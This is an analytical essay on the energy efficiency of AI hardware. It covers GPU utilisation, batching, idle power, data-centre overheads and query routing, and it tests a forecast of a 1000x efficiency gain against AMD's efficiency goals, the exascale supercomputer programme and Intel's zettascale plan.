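A chip generating an answer for one user spends most of its time waiting for memory, because it performs only two operations with each parameter it fetches. Nvidia's B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, or 4 trillion 16-bit parameters, enough for 8 trillion operations. Its 16-bit peak is 2,500 trillion operations per second, so its utilisation is at most about 0.3%. To reach the peak, it would have to process about 310 tokens with each parameter it fetched. Processing a prompt comes much closer to the peak because the model can work on all the prompt's tokens at once.

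Chips also wait for each other. Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange results before they can continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this communication overhead at 10 to 15% for training on 64 GPUs. Developers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like an assembly line, with the data cut into slices. The later groups have nothing to do until the first slice arrives, and the first group has nothing to do while the last slice finishes. With *p* groups and *m* slices, the idle share of the time is:

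Idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

Four groups are idle 25% of the time with 9 slices and 15% with 17, which matches the guide's range of 15 to 25%. Poor placement can waste even more time. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning a job to random machines can make it two to three times slower, because its messages compete for the same network links.

Finally, some chips are idle because operators keep machines in reserve for bursts of requests, or because a failed part has stopped a training run.

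### Utilisation in recent training runs

For training, engineers usually calculate utilisation from the speed of the whole run:

Utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

The best-known recent reference point is Meta's Llama 3.1, for which *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites utilisation of 38 to 43%. Two newer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips had lower utilisation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives 26% for a model that generates images and videos, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady operation, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

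| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% |
| Image and video model, 8 billion parameters | 256 GB200 | 26% |
| Beam | B300 | 18–21% |

All three are at or above the top of the 5 to 20% range, apart from Beam's lower figure, but utilisation is falling. The B300's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second is 2.3 times that of the H100. At 21% utilisation it does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, only 1.2 times the roughly 400 trillion of an H100 at 40%. The models also differ, and Beam activates only some of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilisation harder. Still, a higher peak helps less if the memory and network can't keep up.

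The 26% figure depends on how utilisation is defined. To save memory, the developers discarded intermediate results and calculated them again when needed. Counting this repeated work raises utilisation to 33%, close to the 34% that the chips' own counters recorded. The 26% figure is the right one for energy per useful result, because the repeated arithmetic uses energy without training the model further.

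Monitoring software often shows a much higher number, also called GPU utilisation, which is the share of time the chip is running any program. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested six GPUs in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*. Nvidia chips training on one text at a time showed 40 to 55% by this measure while using only about 1% of their peak arithmetic rate, and an AMD chip showed 100% whatever the workload. Chen and colleagues don't define the utilisation in their 60% goal. If they mean busy time, a cluster could meet the goal while using a tenth of its peak arithmetic rate.

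If they mean arithmetic, 60% is ambitious even for training. In the same tests, chips processing 128 texts at a time averaged 28 to 44%, even though each ran alone, with no network delays. Enskat and Wiesner had switched off the faster attention software, so a well-tuned run could do better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%.

### Four times the utilisation, about half the energy

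Suppose that a chip draws a fixed share *i* of its full power even when it does no arithmetic, and that the rest rises in proportion to utilisation *u*. Compared with a fully used chip, its energy per operation is:

Relative energy per operation = (*i* + (1 − *i*) × *u*) ÷ *u*

Suppose 30% of a chip's full-load power is fixed and the rest scales with utilisation. At 15% utilisation, the chip uses 0.405 ÷ 0.15, or 2.7 times as much energy per operation as when fully used. At 60%, it uses 0.72 ÷ 0.6, or 1.2 times as much. Raising utilisation from 15% to 60% therefore cuts energy per operation by a factor of 2.25, and even full utilisation would cut it by a factor of only 2.7.

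The 30% is an assumption, but measurements suggest it is about right. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises roughly linearly with utilisation when arithmetic is the bottleneck. The chips drew about 60% as much power when processing one text at a time as when processing 128. Extending a line through these two points to full utilisation gives a fixed share of 30 to 40%. This estimate is rough because chips processing a single text are limited by memory, so they don't fit the line well. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded about 110 watts for an Nvidia L40S with a program loaded but idle, or 31% of its 350-watt rating. Without a program loaded, it drew 35 watts.

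The next table shows the saving from reaching 60% utilisation and how much the chips themselves would still have to improve for a silicon factor of 20.

| Utilisation today | Saving, 30% fixed share | Left for the chips | Saving, 60% fixed share | Left for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6x | 3.6x | 8.9x | 2.3x |
| 15% | 2.25x | 8.9x | 3.1x | 6.4x |
| 20% | 1.8x | 10.9x | 2.4x | 8.2x |

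In the middle case, chips have to become 8.9 times as efficient in ten years, or 1.24 times a year. That is slightly below the recent trend for a fixed number format. The silicon factor of 20 is therefore fairly plausible if it includes the whole gain from utilisation, but then that gain can't also count towards the system-level factor of 5.

### Batching and its limits

Batching is the most effective way to raise utilisation when answering requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that running 64 queries at a time on a B200, instead of one, raised accuracy per joule 11.2x for Qwen3-14B, 11.8x for Qwen3-8B and 19.7x for GPT-OSS-120B.

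With batching, Qwen3-8B's energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules, while the chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts. Dividing energy by power shows that the chip completed a query every 25 seconds before batching and every 0.62 seconds with it. The chip therefore handled about 41 times as many queries per second, but its higher power limited the energy gain to 11.8x.

These figures also give an estimate of utilisation in serving, which is measured less often than utilisation in training. Memory limits a single user to about 0.3% of the chip's peak, so 41 times as much work uses at most about 15%, counting only token generation. This is within the range given by Chen and colleagues, and suggests that even a well-filled server uses only a small part of its arithmetic capacity.

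But the chip was already close to its 1,000-watt limit. The formula with a 30% fixed share gives only about 405 watts at 15% utilisation, because it leaves out the power needed to move data. If the chip could do four times as much work without exceeding 1,000 watts, the saving would be 3.5x instead of 2.25x. This is an upper limit, since the extra arithmetic would also need power and the chip might have to slow down. A reasonable range for going from 15% to 60% utilisation is therefore 2.25x to 3.5x, which would leave 5.7x to 8.9x for the chips.

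The much larger gain for GPT-OSS-120B is surprising, because 64 queries together use most of its experts and so need far more data from memory than one query does. A likely reason is that the chip was unusually inefficient at running single queries. GPT-OSS-120B used about 10,600 joules for a single query, more than Qwen3-8B, even though it activates fewer parameters per token. Longer answers could also explain part of the difference.

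Batching helps less with long texts, because each request needs its own key-value cache, and these caches soon fill the memory. The table shows the effect for Llama 3.1 8B on a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory.

| Text per request | Requests in the batch | Data read per token, alone | Data read per token, in the batch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 64 | 16.1 GB | 0.38 GB | 42x |
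| 10,000 tokens | 64 | 17.3 GB | 1.56 GB | 11x |
| 100,000 tokens | 13 (memory full) | 29.1 GB | 14.3 GB | 2.0x |

If agents with long working histories come to account for much of the demand, requests will be harder to batch, and utilisation could fall. Smaller caches would prevent this, but the algorithmic factor probably already includes them.

Large operators already batch their requests, so they have made most of the 11x to 20x gain. They can enlarge their batches further, but users then wait longer for each token. An operator who still handles requests one by one could make the full gain.

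### Serving software

Several programs that Chen and colleagues recommend make batches larger or reduce the data that each request needs. PagedAttention stores the cache in small blocks instead of reserving room for the longest possible answer, so more requests fit in memory. RadixAttention keeps the cache for text that many requests share, such as a company's standing instructions, so the server processes that text only once. FlashAttention computes attention piece by piece in the chip's own memory to avoid writing large intermediate results to the slower memory outside. All three date from 2022 or 2023, so a careful operator already had them before the ten-year period began.

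Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models with three popular serving programs, and accuracy per watt differed by only 3 to 12%. But the test ran one query at a time, and these programs differ most in how they combine many requests, so it is weak evidence about a busy data centre.

A newer method is to process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. Processing prompts keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while generating answers leaves them waiting for data from memory. If both jobs share a chip, a long prompt delays every answer in progress, so operators keep batches smaller than they otherwise would. With separate groups, they can choose the batch size, clock speed and type of chip to suit each job.

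The drawback is that the cache has to travel from one group to the other. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B produces about a billion bits of cache. Today's plug-in optical links use 19 picojoules per bit, so sending it takes 0.02 joules, which is negligible beside the 548 joules for a batched query to a model of similar size. The benefit is harder to calculate. Suppose half of a chip's energy during generation goes to circuits whose clock speed an operator can reduce. If memory is the bottleneck, the operator can lower their clock speed and voltage by 20% without slowing the answer. Those circuits then use about half as much power, which reduces the whole chip's energy use by a factor of 1.3.

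Power capping applies the same principle to all work. An operator sets a limit on a chip's power, and the chip lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay below it. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, the work takes longer, so the chip's fixed power draw adds up for longer as well. With a clock speed *f* relative to normal, a voltage that falls in proportion, and a fixed share of 30%:

Relative energy = 0.3 ÷ *f* + 0.7 × *f*²

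Lowering the clock speed by 20% cuts energy use by a factor of 1.2 but makes the work take 25% longer. Energy use is lowest at about 40% below the normal clock speed, where it falls by a factor of 1.3 and the work takes two thirds longer. Few operators would accept such a large slowdown, and the saving overlaps with that from lower-voltage chip design, which the silicon factor may already include.

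### Chips that wait with a program loaded

Lei and colleagues recorded the power and activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing. These periods made up 19.7% of the time that programs were loaded and 10.7% of the energy. Nearly half of them followed a data transfer between the GPU and the rest of the server, and another 17% followed network traffic, so the GPUs were often waiting for data.

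The waste depends heavily on the type of work:

| Workload | Energy used while loaded but inactive | Gain from eliminating it |
|---|---|---|
| University training | 6% | 1.06x |
| University inference in batches | 7% | 1.08x |
| University serving | 48% | 1.9x |
| Replays of commercial request patterns | 7–65% | 1.08–2.9x |

For the last row, Lei and colleagues sent their own L40S chips requests that matched the timing and lengths recorded in services from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese model family Qwen. They used a fixed number of chips, but a commercial operator can turn machines off or give them other work when demand drops, so 65% is probably too high for a well-run service.

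They also tested two remedies. One lowered a chip's clock speed whenever it was inactive. The other sent requests to as few chips as possible, so that the rest could stay fully idle. Both saved energy but made users wait much longer. Better scheduling could reduce this trade-off by mixing urgent requests with work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. Chips that use less power while inactive would solve it more directly, though that would count as a silicon gain.

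Failures are another source of waste in training. The slow start after each restart lowered Beam's average utilisation from 21% to 18%, so avoiding restarts would have made the run about 1.17 times as fast. Nvidia claims that failures and restarts take 10% of the power in data centres, and that as little as 60% goes into actual AI work (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). Nvidia sells products meant to reduce such losses, so it has a reason to choose a striking figure, but even eliminating all of the other 40% would bring a gain of only 1.7x.

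### The ceiling on overheads

Cooling and power supply offer the least room for improvement at the best sites. Google's data centres average a PUE of 1.09, so perfect cooling and power delivery would improve their efficiency by a factor of at most 1.09. A data centre with a PUE of 1.5 could gain at most a factor of 1.5, or 1.4 by matching Google.

PUE misses some overhead because it counts all the electricity used inside a server as useful, including what is used by fans and lost in conversion to the low voltage that chips need. Suppose a group of servers draws 100 kilowatts, of which fans use 10, and the building's cooling and power supply add 20. The total is 120 kilowatts and the PUE is 1.20. If liquid cooling eliminates the fans and the building's overhead falls to 19, the total drops by 9% to 109 kilowatts, but the PUE worsens to 1.21. Similarly, raising the efficiency of a server's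 power supply from 92% to 96% cuts energy use by a factor of 1.04 without improving the PUE.

Eliminating all energy use outside the accelerators sets a stricter ceiling of 1.7x, since accelerators use 58% of the energy of a Gemini prompt. No real system can reach it, because accelerators need processors to supply them with data and some reserve capacity for busy periods. Even halving the other energy use would be a considerable achievement, and it would bring a gain of 1.26x.

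Overheads can therefore supply only a small part of the 5x. Even if the impossible 1.7x were achieved, another 2.9x would have to come from doing more work with each joule the accelerators use, mainly through higher utilisation.

It is safer to take silicon and systems together, since the forecast needs 20 × 5 = 100x from the two. If better utilisation cuts energy use by a factor of 2.25 to 3.5 and operators halve the energy used outside the accelerators, the chips must become 23 to 35 times as efficient to reach 100x. At a fixed number format, the recent trend would make them 10 to 12 times as efficient. The combined gain would then be about 28x to 53x, roughly a quarter to a half of what the forecast needs. Operators who start from very low utilisation could come closer.

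This is consistent with AMD's claim, reported in TechRadar's *'Same compute, fewer resources'* (2026), that its rack-scale systems are already about four times as energy-efficient as in 2024, since that gain comes partly from better chips.

### Sending easy queries to small models

Routing could save more than any of these measures. A router estimates how hard a query is and sends it to the smallest model likely to answer it correctly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. The baseline sent every query to Qwen3-235B on an H200, in batches of 16. The alternative used four small models on Apple's M4 Max for the 80.7% of queries that at least one of them could answer.

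| Router | Energy saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 5.1x |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 2.8x |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 1.9x |

A perfect router would thus supply the whole system-level factor, and a realistic one more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. But the savings are suspiciously close to the share of queries that move to small models. A router that is right 80% of the time moves 64.6% of the queries (0.8 × 80.7%) and saves 64.3% of the energy. The simulation thus treats small models as using almost no energy. If easy and hard queries need similar energy on the large model, the figures for the perfect router imply that a small model uses about 0.4% as much energy per query as the large one.

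The study's own measurements make this hard to believe. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four models, used about 840 joules per query on the M4 Max with 4-bit parameters. For that to be 0.4% of the large model's energy use, the large model would have to use about 230,000 joules per query. At that rate, an H200 drawing its maximum 700 watts and handling 16 queries at a time would need almost an hour and a half to answer them.

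A less extreme assumption is that a small model uses a fifth as much energy, which is roughly the ratio of active parameters in Qwen3-4B (4 billion) to those in Qwen3-235B (22 billion). The perfect router would then save 2.8x and the 80% router 2.1x. These gains may still be too high, because the large model benefits from batching while the small ones run alone.

The simulation also assumes that the router errs only by sending easy queries to the large model, which wastes energy but keeps the quality of the answer. Real routers also send hard queries to small models. The user then gets a worse answer, or the system has to detect the failure and run the large model as well.

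Whether routing counts as a system-level gain depends partly on definition. The router belongs to the serving system, and an operator can install it without changing any model or chip. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to smaller models, and routing raises tasks per operation, which is the algorithmic term in the identity for tasks per joule. If the algorithmic 10x already assumes that small models replace large ones wherever they are good enough, a further 3x for routing counts the same replacement twice.

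One way to separate them is to keep the set of models fixed. Savings from choosing better among existing models then belong to the system, while additional savings from a new small model that can take more of the queries belong to algorithms. By this rule, routing counts towards the 5x for operators who now send everything to one large model. Google already uses small models to classify and route Gemini prompts, so it has less to gain.

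### Efficient and ordinary operators

The system-level gain therefore depends mostly on where an operator starts. The next table applies the formula to invented operators, with a 30% fixed share, and multiplies the result by PUE. The last column shows what each operator would gain by reaching 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.05.

| Operator | Utilisation | PUE | Relative energy per operation | Possible gain |
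|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 1.5 | 10.1 | 8.0x |
| Intermediate | 15% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.6x |
| Efficient | 40% | 1.09 | 1.6 | 1.25x |

With the same chips, the ordinary operator uses 6.4 times as much energy per operation as the efficient one, so the gap between operators already exceeds the forecast factor of 5. Better management could supply most of that factor without new technology if the forecast refers to the average system, but very little of the gain is still available if it refers to the best system.

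Many companies seem to use their chips badly. In a September 2026 survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 81% of those running AI in production said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. These are respondents' impressions, not measurements. Idle time also wastes less energy than it seems to. A chip that works at full power half the time and draws 30% of that power otherwise uses only 23% of its energy while idle, so running it at full power all the time would make it 1.3x as energy-efficient.

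Ordinary data centres may not be able to copy the efficient ones quickly. Chen and colleagues write that 85% of data centres supply less than 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A group of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each drawing up to 1,200 watts, needs up to 86 kilowatts for the GPUs alone. Most sites would need new power supplies and liquid cooling to install one. Companies could instead move their work to the large cloud providers, which can also combine requests from many customers into larger batches.

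Chen and colleagues expect a shift in the other direction, from the cloud to vehicles, robots and personal devices. A device with one user can't share each read of the model's parameters among many requests. On Qwen3-8B, a B200 handling 64 queries at once had 28 times the accuracy per joule of an M4 Max handling one, so moving this work to the desktop would cancel far more than a fivefold gain. Phones do much better because their chips draw little power. Running the smaller Qwen3-4B with 4-bit parameters, an iPhone 16 Pro achieved about the same accuracy per joule as the batched B200 did with Qwen3-8B, although it answered fewer questions correctly.

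## Earlier and competing forecasts, and how they turned out

Earlier multi-year targets for energy efficiency have had mixed results. The chip maker AMD met two and says it is ahead of schedule on a third. A US effort to build a far faster supercomputer within a fixed power limit succeeded seven years late. The supercomputer target and one of AMD's both required a gain of about 2x a year, the same pace as the 1000x forecast. Much of the difference in outcome comes from the choice of what to measure.

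### AMD's laptop chips

In 2014 AMD set out to make its laptop processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020, a gain of 1.7x a year. AMD (2020) reported a gain of 31.7x. Koomey's law would have given 14.1x over the same six years, according to KitGuru's *AMD exceeds its 25x20 energy efficiency goal*.

The measure covered typical use, including the time a laptop spends idle. The Next Platform's *AMD Draws 30X Efficiency Increase Line In The Datacenter Silicon* reports that common tasks ran five times faster and power consumption fell by 84%, a combined gain of 5 ÷ 0.16, or 31x. A busy accelerator has much less idle power to save. AMD was also helped by its 2014 baseline chip, which Cutress (2020), in *AMD Succeeds in its 25x20 Goal*, calls "admittedly a very low bar".

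### Computing nodes: 30x promised, 38x reported

AMD (2021) then promised a 30x gain between 2020 and 2025, or 1.97x a year, for nodes that do AI training and scientific computing. Each node is a server with one ordinary processor and four GPUs. In June 2025, AMD (2025) announced that it had reached 38x.

AMD had a head start because its baseline GPU, the MI50, was already a generation old. By AMD's own scores, its node for 2021, the year of the announcement, was already 3.9x as efficient as the baseline. To reach 30x by 2025, AMD needed a further 7.7x over four years, or 1.67x a year. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Aims to Increase Chip Efficiency by 30x by 2025 (Updated)* (2021) warned that AMD could make a large and fairly easy gain just by adding dedicated circuits for 16-bit numbers.

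The same article gives AMD's baseline figures, which allow a rough check of the 38x. The 2020 node drew 1,582 watts, and each MI50 performed 21.56 trillion 16-bit or 5.26 trillion 64-bit operations per second in AMD's tests. The MI355X, the GPU behind the 38x, draws up to 1,400 watts, and Lockwood lists its peak speeds. The table favours AMD because it uses peak speeds for the new GPUs and ignores the rest of the new node.

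| Arithmetic on the new GPUs | 2020 node (billion operations per joule) | Four MI355X GPUs (billion operations per joule) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 13 | 56 | 4.2x |
| 16-bit | 55 | 1,800 | 33x |
| 8-bit, against the 16-bit baseline | 55 | 3,600 | 66x |

AMD weights AI training and scientific computing by their expected electricity use, and its *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* gives AI training 87% of the total. With 16-bit training, the combined gain could therefore be at most about 29x, below the 38x and even slightly below the original goal. Reaching 38x required a gain of about 43x in AI training, which 8-bit arithmetic could provide at two thirds of its peak speed.

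AMD also adjusts its scores for idle time and PUE, which could account for part of the difference. But shorter number formats are the more likely explanation. The 2021 announcement gave 16-bit formats as examples of what AMD would test, while the footnote to the 2025 result mentions only "ML math". Naffziger, the AMD engineer in charge of the goal, credits support for 8-bit formats, among other improvements, in the update *Accelerating Energy Efficiency at AMD*.

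The 8-bit gain benefits developers who train in 8 bits, but few did in 2025. AMD estimates, in its calculations for a later goal, that 84% of training operations that year still used 16 bits. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic gained at most 4.2x in five years, or 1.33x a year. Their work hardly affected the score, because AMD updated the weights every year and the growth of AI shifted them towards training.

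### Racks: 20x by 2030

AMD's current goal is a 20x gain from 2024 to 2030, or 1.65x a year, for a whole rack. It covers training and inference, and it includes the rack's network, fans and pumps but not the building's cooling. In August 2026, AMD (2026) estimated that it had reached 4x, ahead of the roughly 3x planned for that point. Its 2025 figure was slightly behind plan, at 1.7x instead of 1.9x.

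AMD calculates the score from estimates of how much faster each new rack is at arithmetic, reading memory and moving data between GPUs, rather than by running a model and metering the energy. It combines the three estimates using fixed weights, divides by the increase in power, and averages the results for training and inference.

| Weights | Arithmetic | Memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
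| Training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Inference, 2025 version | 45% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Inference, 2026 version | 35% | 50% | 15% |

The new weights for inference are more realistic, since memory usually limits how fast a chip generates text. But AMD changed the weights after setting the goal and has not published the 2026 score under the old ones.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient* describes the 4x figure as an estimate, not a benchmark result. AMD lacked complete measurements for its newest GPU, the MI455X, so it modelled the missing figures and expects the final score to be within 5% of the estimate. A score 5% lower would still be 3.8x, so the modelling makes little difference if AMD is right about the margin.

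Assumptions about number formats matter more. AMD assumes that developers will use shorter numbers each year:

| Share of operations | Training, 2024 | Training, 2026 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93% | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| 8-bit | 7% | 32% | 34% | 45% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, this shift alone makes arithmetic up to 1.3x faster in training and 2.0x faster in inference. The effect on the final score depends on how AMD combines the figures, which its footnotes don't fully explain. As a rough estimate, keeping the 2024 mix would reduce the 4x to between 2.5x and 3.4x. The shift is plausible but can't continue for long.

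The baseline seems to have moved as well. In 2025, AMD illustrated its goal by calculating that 276 of its 2024 racks would train a typical model in a month using about 7 gigawatt-hours, which implies 35 kilowatts per rack. In the 2026 version, 570 racks of the same kind need two weeks and 9 gigawatt-hours for a model of almost the same size, or 47 kilowatts per rack. Each rack does nearly the same work per second in both versions, but is about 1.3x less efficient in the newer one. AMD also raised its energy figure for the 2030 rack, from 350 to 450 megawatt-hours. The ratio is still 20x, but the rack promised for 2030 now uses about 1.3x as much energy for the same job.

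A benchmark result partly supports AMD's reported progress. AMD says the MI355X completed a fine-tuning task in MLPerf Training, an industry test of training speed, 3.5 times as fast as the MI300X, the GPU in the 2024 rack. Rated power rose from 750 to 1,400 watts, so if both GPUs ran at full power, work per joule rose 1.9x. That is close to the 1.7x on AMD's own scale for the same two GPUs, but the 1.9x includes the effects of a year of software improvements and a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

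In May 2024, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made a forecast that fell between the two goals, saying that AMD was on track for more than 100x by 2026 or 2027, measured from the 2020 node (Tom's Hardware, *Lisa Su says AMD is on track to a 100x power efficiency*, 2024). AMD's published scores on that scale end in 2025, so there is no official result. Multiplying the 2024 node score of 28.3x by the 4x for racks gives 113x. Starting from the 2025 node score gives 89x, because the step from the MI300X to the MI355X counts as only 1.34x for nodes but 1.7x for racks. Su's forecast may therefore have come true or just missed, depending on which scale is used for that step.

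### From 20x to 100x

When AMD set the rack goal, it added that better software and algorithms could multiply the gain by up to 5, for a total of up to 100x by 2030. The 2025 version of AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* bases the 5x on a statistical analysis of how much accuracy models achieve per parameter on tests such as MMLU. It names mixture-of-experts and state-space models as examples of techniques that would deliver the gain.

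Accuracy per parameter is a poor guide to energy. It has the same ceiling as accuracy per joule, and mixture-of-experts models save energy by leaving most of their parameters unused rather than by having fewer. AMD also mentions lower precision as a source of the 5x, but the 20x already assumes it, so some of the gain may be counted twice.

The forecast by Chen and colleagues also includes the numbers 20 and 5, but they mean different things there. AMD's 20x covers both the chips and the rest of the rack, so it corresponds to the silicon and system parts of the forecast combined.

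| | AMD, six years | Annual rate | *AI+HW 2035*, ten years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and systems | 20x | 1.65x | 100x | 1.58x |
| Algorithms | 5x | 1.31x | 10x | 1.26x |
| Together | 100x | 2.15x | 1000x | 2.0x |

The two splits are almost identical on a logarithmic scale, with about a third of the gain coming from algorithms in each. This match doesn't strongly confirm the forecast, because AMD's 5x is as rough as the forecast's 10x. But a major chip maker does plan for roughly the hardware progress that the forecast needs until 2030, partly by using lower-precision numbers. The current version of AMD's page no longer mentions the 5x or the 100x, though StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024* (2026) still reported the 100x as a possibility.

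### A conjecture of 10,000x more inference

To support its 5x, AMD cited a 2022 paper co-written by David Patterson and Jeff Dean of Google. Patterson and Dean later hosted the San Francisco dinner where about 20 researchers and company leaders made much higher estimates. According to SIGARCH's *How AI Will Reshape Computer Systems by 2035* (2026), the group conjectured that the world would do 10,000x more AI inference in five years, with 50x from algorithms, 50x from systems and hardware, and 4x from more data centres.

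Excluding the new data centres, the gain is 50 × 50 = 2500x, or 4.8x a year, a rate that would reach 1000x in less than four and a half years. But 2500x is an efficiency gain only if quadrupling data-centre capacity also quadruples power use. If part of the 50x hardware gain comes from faster chips that draw more power, the gain per joule is smaller.

The group gave several reasons for expecting a 50x gain from algorithms. The transformer dates only from 2017 and has led to a rapid series of inventions. Training has steadily needed less data and computation. Humans learn from about 1,000 times less data than the largest models, which means much better learning methods must be possible. Research into which parts of current AI are necessary may also reveal more efficient ways to get the same results.

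Most of these reasons are about learning, but the conjecture is about inference, and a model that learns from less data doesn't necessarily use less energy per answer. The last reason applies more directly to inference, but it is a hope about future research. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen about 3x a year, excluding hardware gains, which is better evidence. If that rate continued for five years and energy use fell as fast as prices, the gain would be 243x, well over 50x.

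The 50x from systems and hardware is harder to believe. It requires 2.2x a year, while AMD's plan for its racks would give only 12x in five years, or about 1.6x a year. The group expects more specialised chips, and expects AI to make designing them faster and cheaper. Cheaper design would help most where demand is too small to justify a custom chip today. But large language models already have highly specialised hardware, and Nvidia's GPUs now lose only about a tenth of their energy to instruction overhead.

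The dinner followed the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders can't tell who proposed the numbers or who disagreed. According to the published account, the numbers are hypothetical. They are best read as a sign that some leading experts consider 1000x in ten years too cautious.

### The exaflop in 20 megawatts

The best precedent with a clear outcome is the exascale supercomputer. In 2008 a study group sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame examined whether the United States could build an exaflop machine by 2015. Such a machine performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, which was 1000 times the speed of Roadrunner, then the fastest machine. The study set a power limit of 20 megawatts, so the machine would have to perform 50 billion operations per joule.

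The group concluded that known technology was not good enough. According to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), an exaflop machine built with 2008 technology would have drawn more than 600 megawatts, and a stripped-down one built with the technology projected for 2015 would have drawn more than 150. The group's most aggressive design would still have needed 67 megawatts. In his summary for IEEE Spectrum (2011), Kogge called the conclusion "rather glum".

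The US Department of Energy then paid six companies more than $300 million over eight years to make chips more reliable and reduce their power use. The result was Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier, which passed an exaflop in 2022. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, give its measured efficiency as 52.2 billion operations per joule, or 19 megawatts per exaflop. Frontier met the power target seven years after the original date. It was also four years later than the laboratory's revised goal of 2018, a year chosen partly because it matched the exponent in 10¹⁸, as associate director Jeff Nichols told The Next Platform.

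Energy per operation fell by slightly more than 100x between Roadrunner and Frontier. Achieving that in the planned seven years would have required a gain of 1.9x a year, nearly the pace of the 1000x forecast. It took fourteen years, a rate of 1.4x a year. If the 100x that Chen and colleagues expect from silicon and systems also took twice as long as planned, the gain in the first ten years would be only 10x, about in line with recent trends for a fixed number format.

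The comparison is strict because the measure stayed the same. Frontier had to run Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations, in 64-bit arithmetic, and its operators measured the power it used. Lower-precision numbers and better algorithms couldn't improve the result. The 1000x forecast includes gains from both, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way.

Even so, Frontier met the goal only in part. The study had called for a 1000x gain in memory and data transfer as well as in arithmetic. Kogge and Dally show that, relative to arithmetic speed, memory capacity fell more than tenfold and memory bandwidth more than threefold. They conclude that Frontier achieved the exascale goals for work dominated by arithmetic but not for work that depends on memory. Running a language model for a single user depends on memory.

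Frontier also differed from the machine the study group had imagined, which shows that a forecast can come true by a different route from the one expected. The group had designed a system with a huge number of small, identical processors. Frontier instead combines ordinary processors with large GPUs, which the group had not foreseen, and it cools chips that draw 500 watts each.

### Intel's zettascale plan

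In 2021 Intel announced plans for an even faster thousandfold gain, from an exaflop in 2022 to a zettaflop (10²¹ operations per second) in 2027 or 2028. Jeff McVeigh, an Intel vice president, confirmed the dates in an interview with Sieslack, *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale*. The deadline hasn't passed, but the physics already makes success very unlikely.

Raja Koduri, who led Intel's graphics and accelerator business, split the gain into factors much as Chen and colleagues later did. He wrote them on a notepad, photographed for ServeTheHome's *Raja's Chip Notes Lay Out Intel's Path to Zettascale*, as 16x for architecture, 5x for the manufacturing process, 3x for data movement and 2x for power and cooling. These multiply to 480x, which would take Intel's two-exaflop Aurora supercomputer to 0.96 zettaflops at similar power. The factors overlap, since a better process and less data movement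 also save power. Koduri acknowledged that not everything in the plan had been invented yet.

According to ServeTheHome, Intel's zettaflop plan referred to 64-bit arithmetic and a machine of about 50 megawatts. A year later, Kogge and Dally estimated that a 64-bit operation might use 2 to 3 picojoules by 2036, instead of 10. At a zettaflop, the arithmetic alone would then draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, 40 to 60 times Intel's power budget. If the machine used AMD's MI355X, a 2025 chip, its GPUs would draw about 18 gigawatts at their peak 64-bit efficiency.

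Intel's number for each factor looked plausible, but the product of those numbers exceeded what the circuits could do. Kogge and Dally showed this by multiplying the energy of one operation by the number of operations. The 1000x forecast for AI passes this kind of test because AI can use 4-bit numbers, for which the estimated physical limit on efficiency is hundreds of times above the efficiency of today's chips, and because algorithms can reduce the number of operations.

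### Who sets the target and the measure

The table compares these forecasts, with the rate that each required from its base year to its deadline.

| Forecast | What counts | Period | Target | Annual rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD laptop chips | Typical use, including idle time | 2014–2020 | 25x | 1.7x | 31.7x |
| AMD nodes | Arithmetic per watt, mostly for AI training | 2020–2025 | 30x | 2.0x | 38x, probably with 8-bit numbers |
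| Su's forecast | The same | 2020 to 2026 or 2027 | Over 100x | 1.9–2.2x | No official score, perhaps 89–113x |
| AMD racks | Weighted speed per watt | 2024–2030 | 20x | 1.65x | About 4x after two years |
| Exascale | 64-bit arithmetic per watt | 2008–2015 | About 100x | 1.9x | Reached in 2022 |
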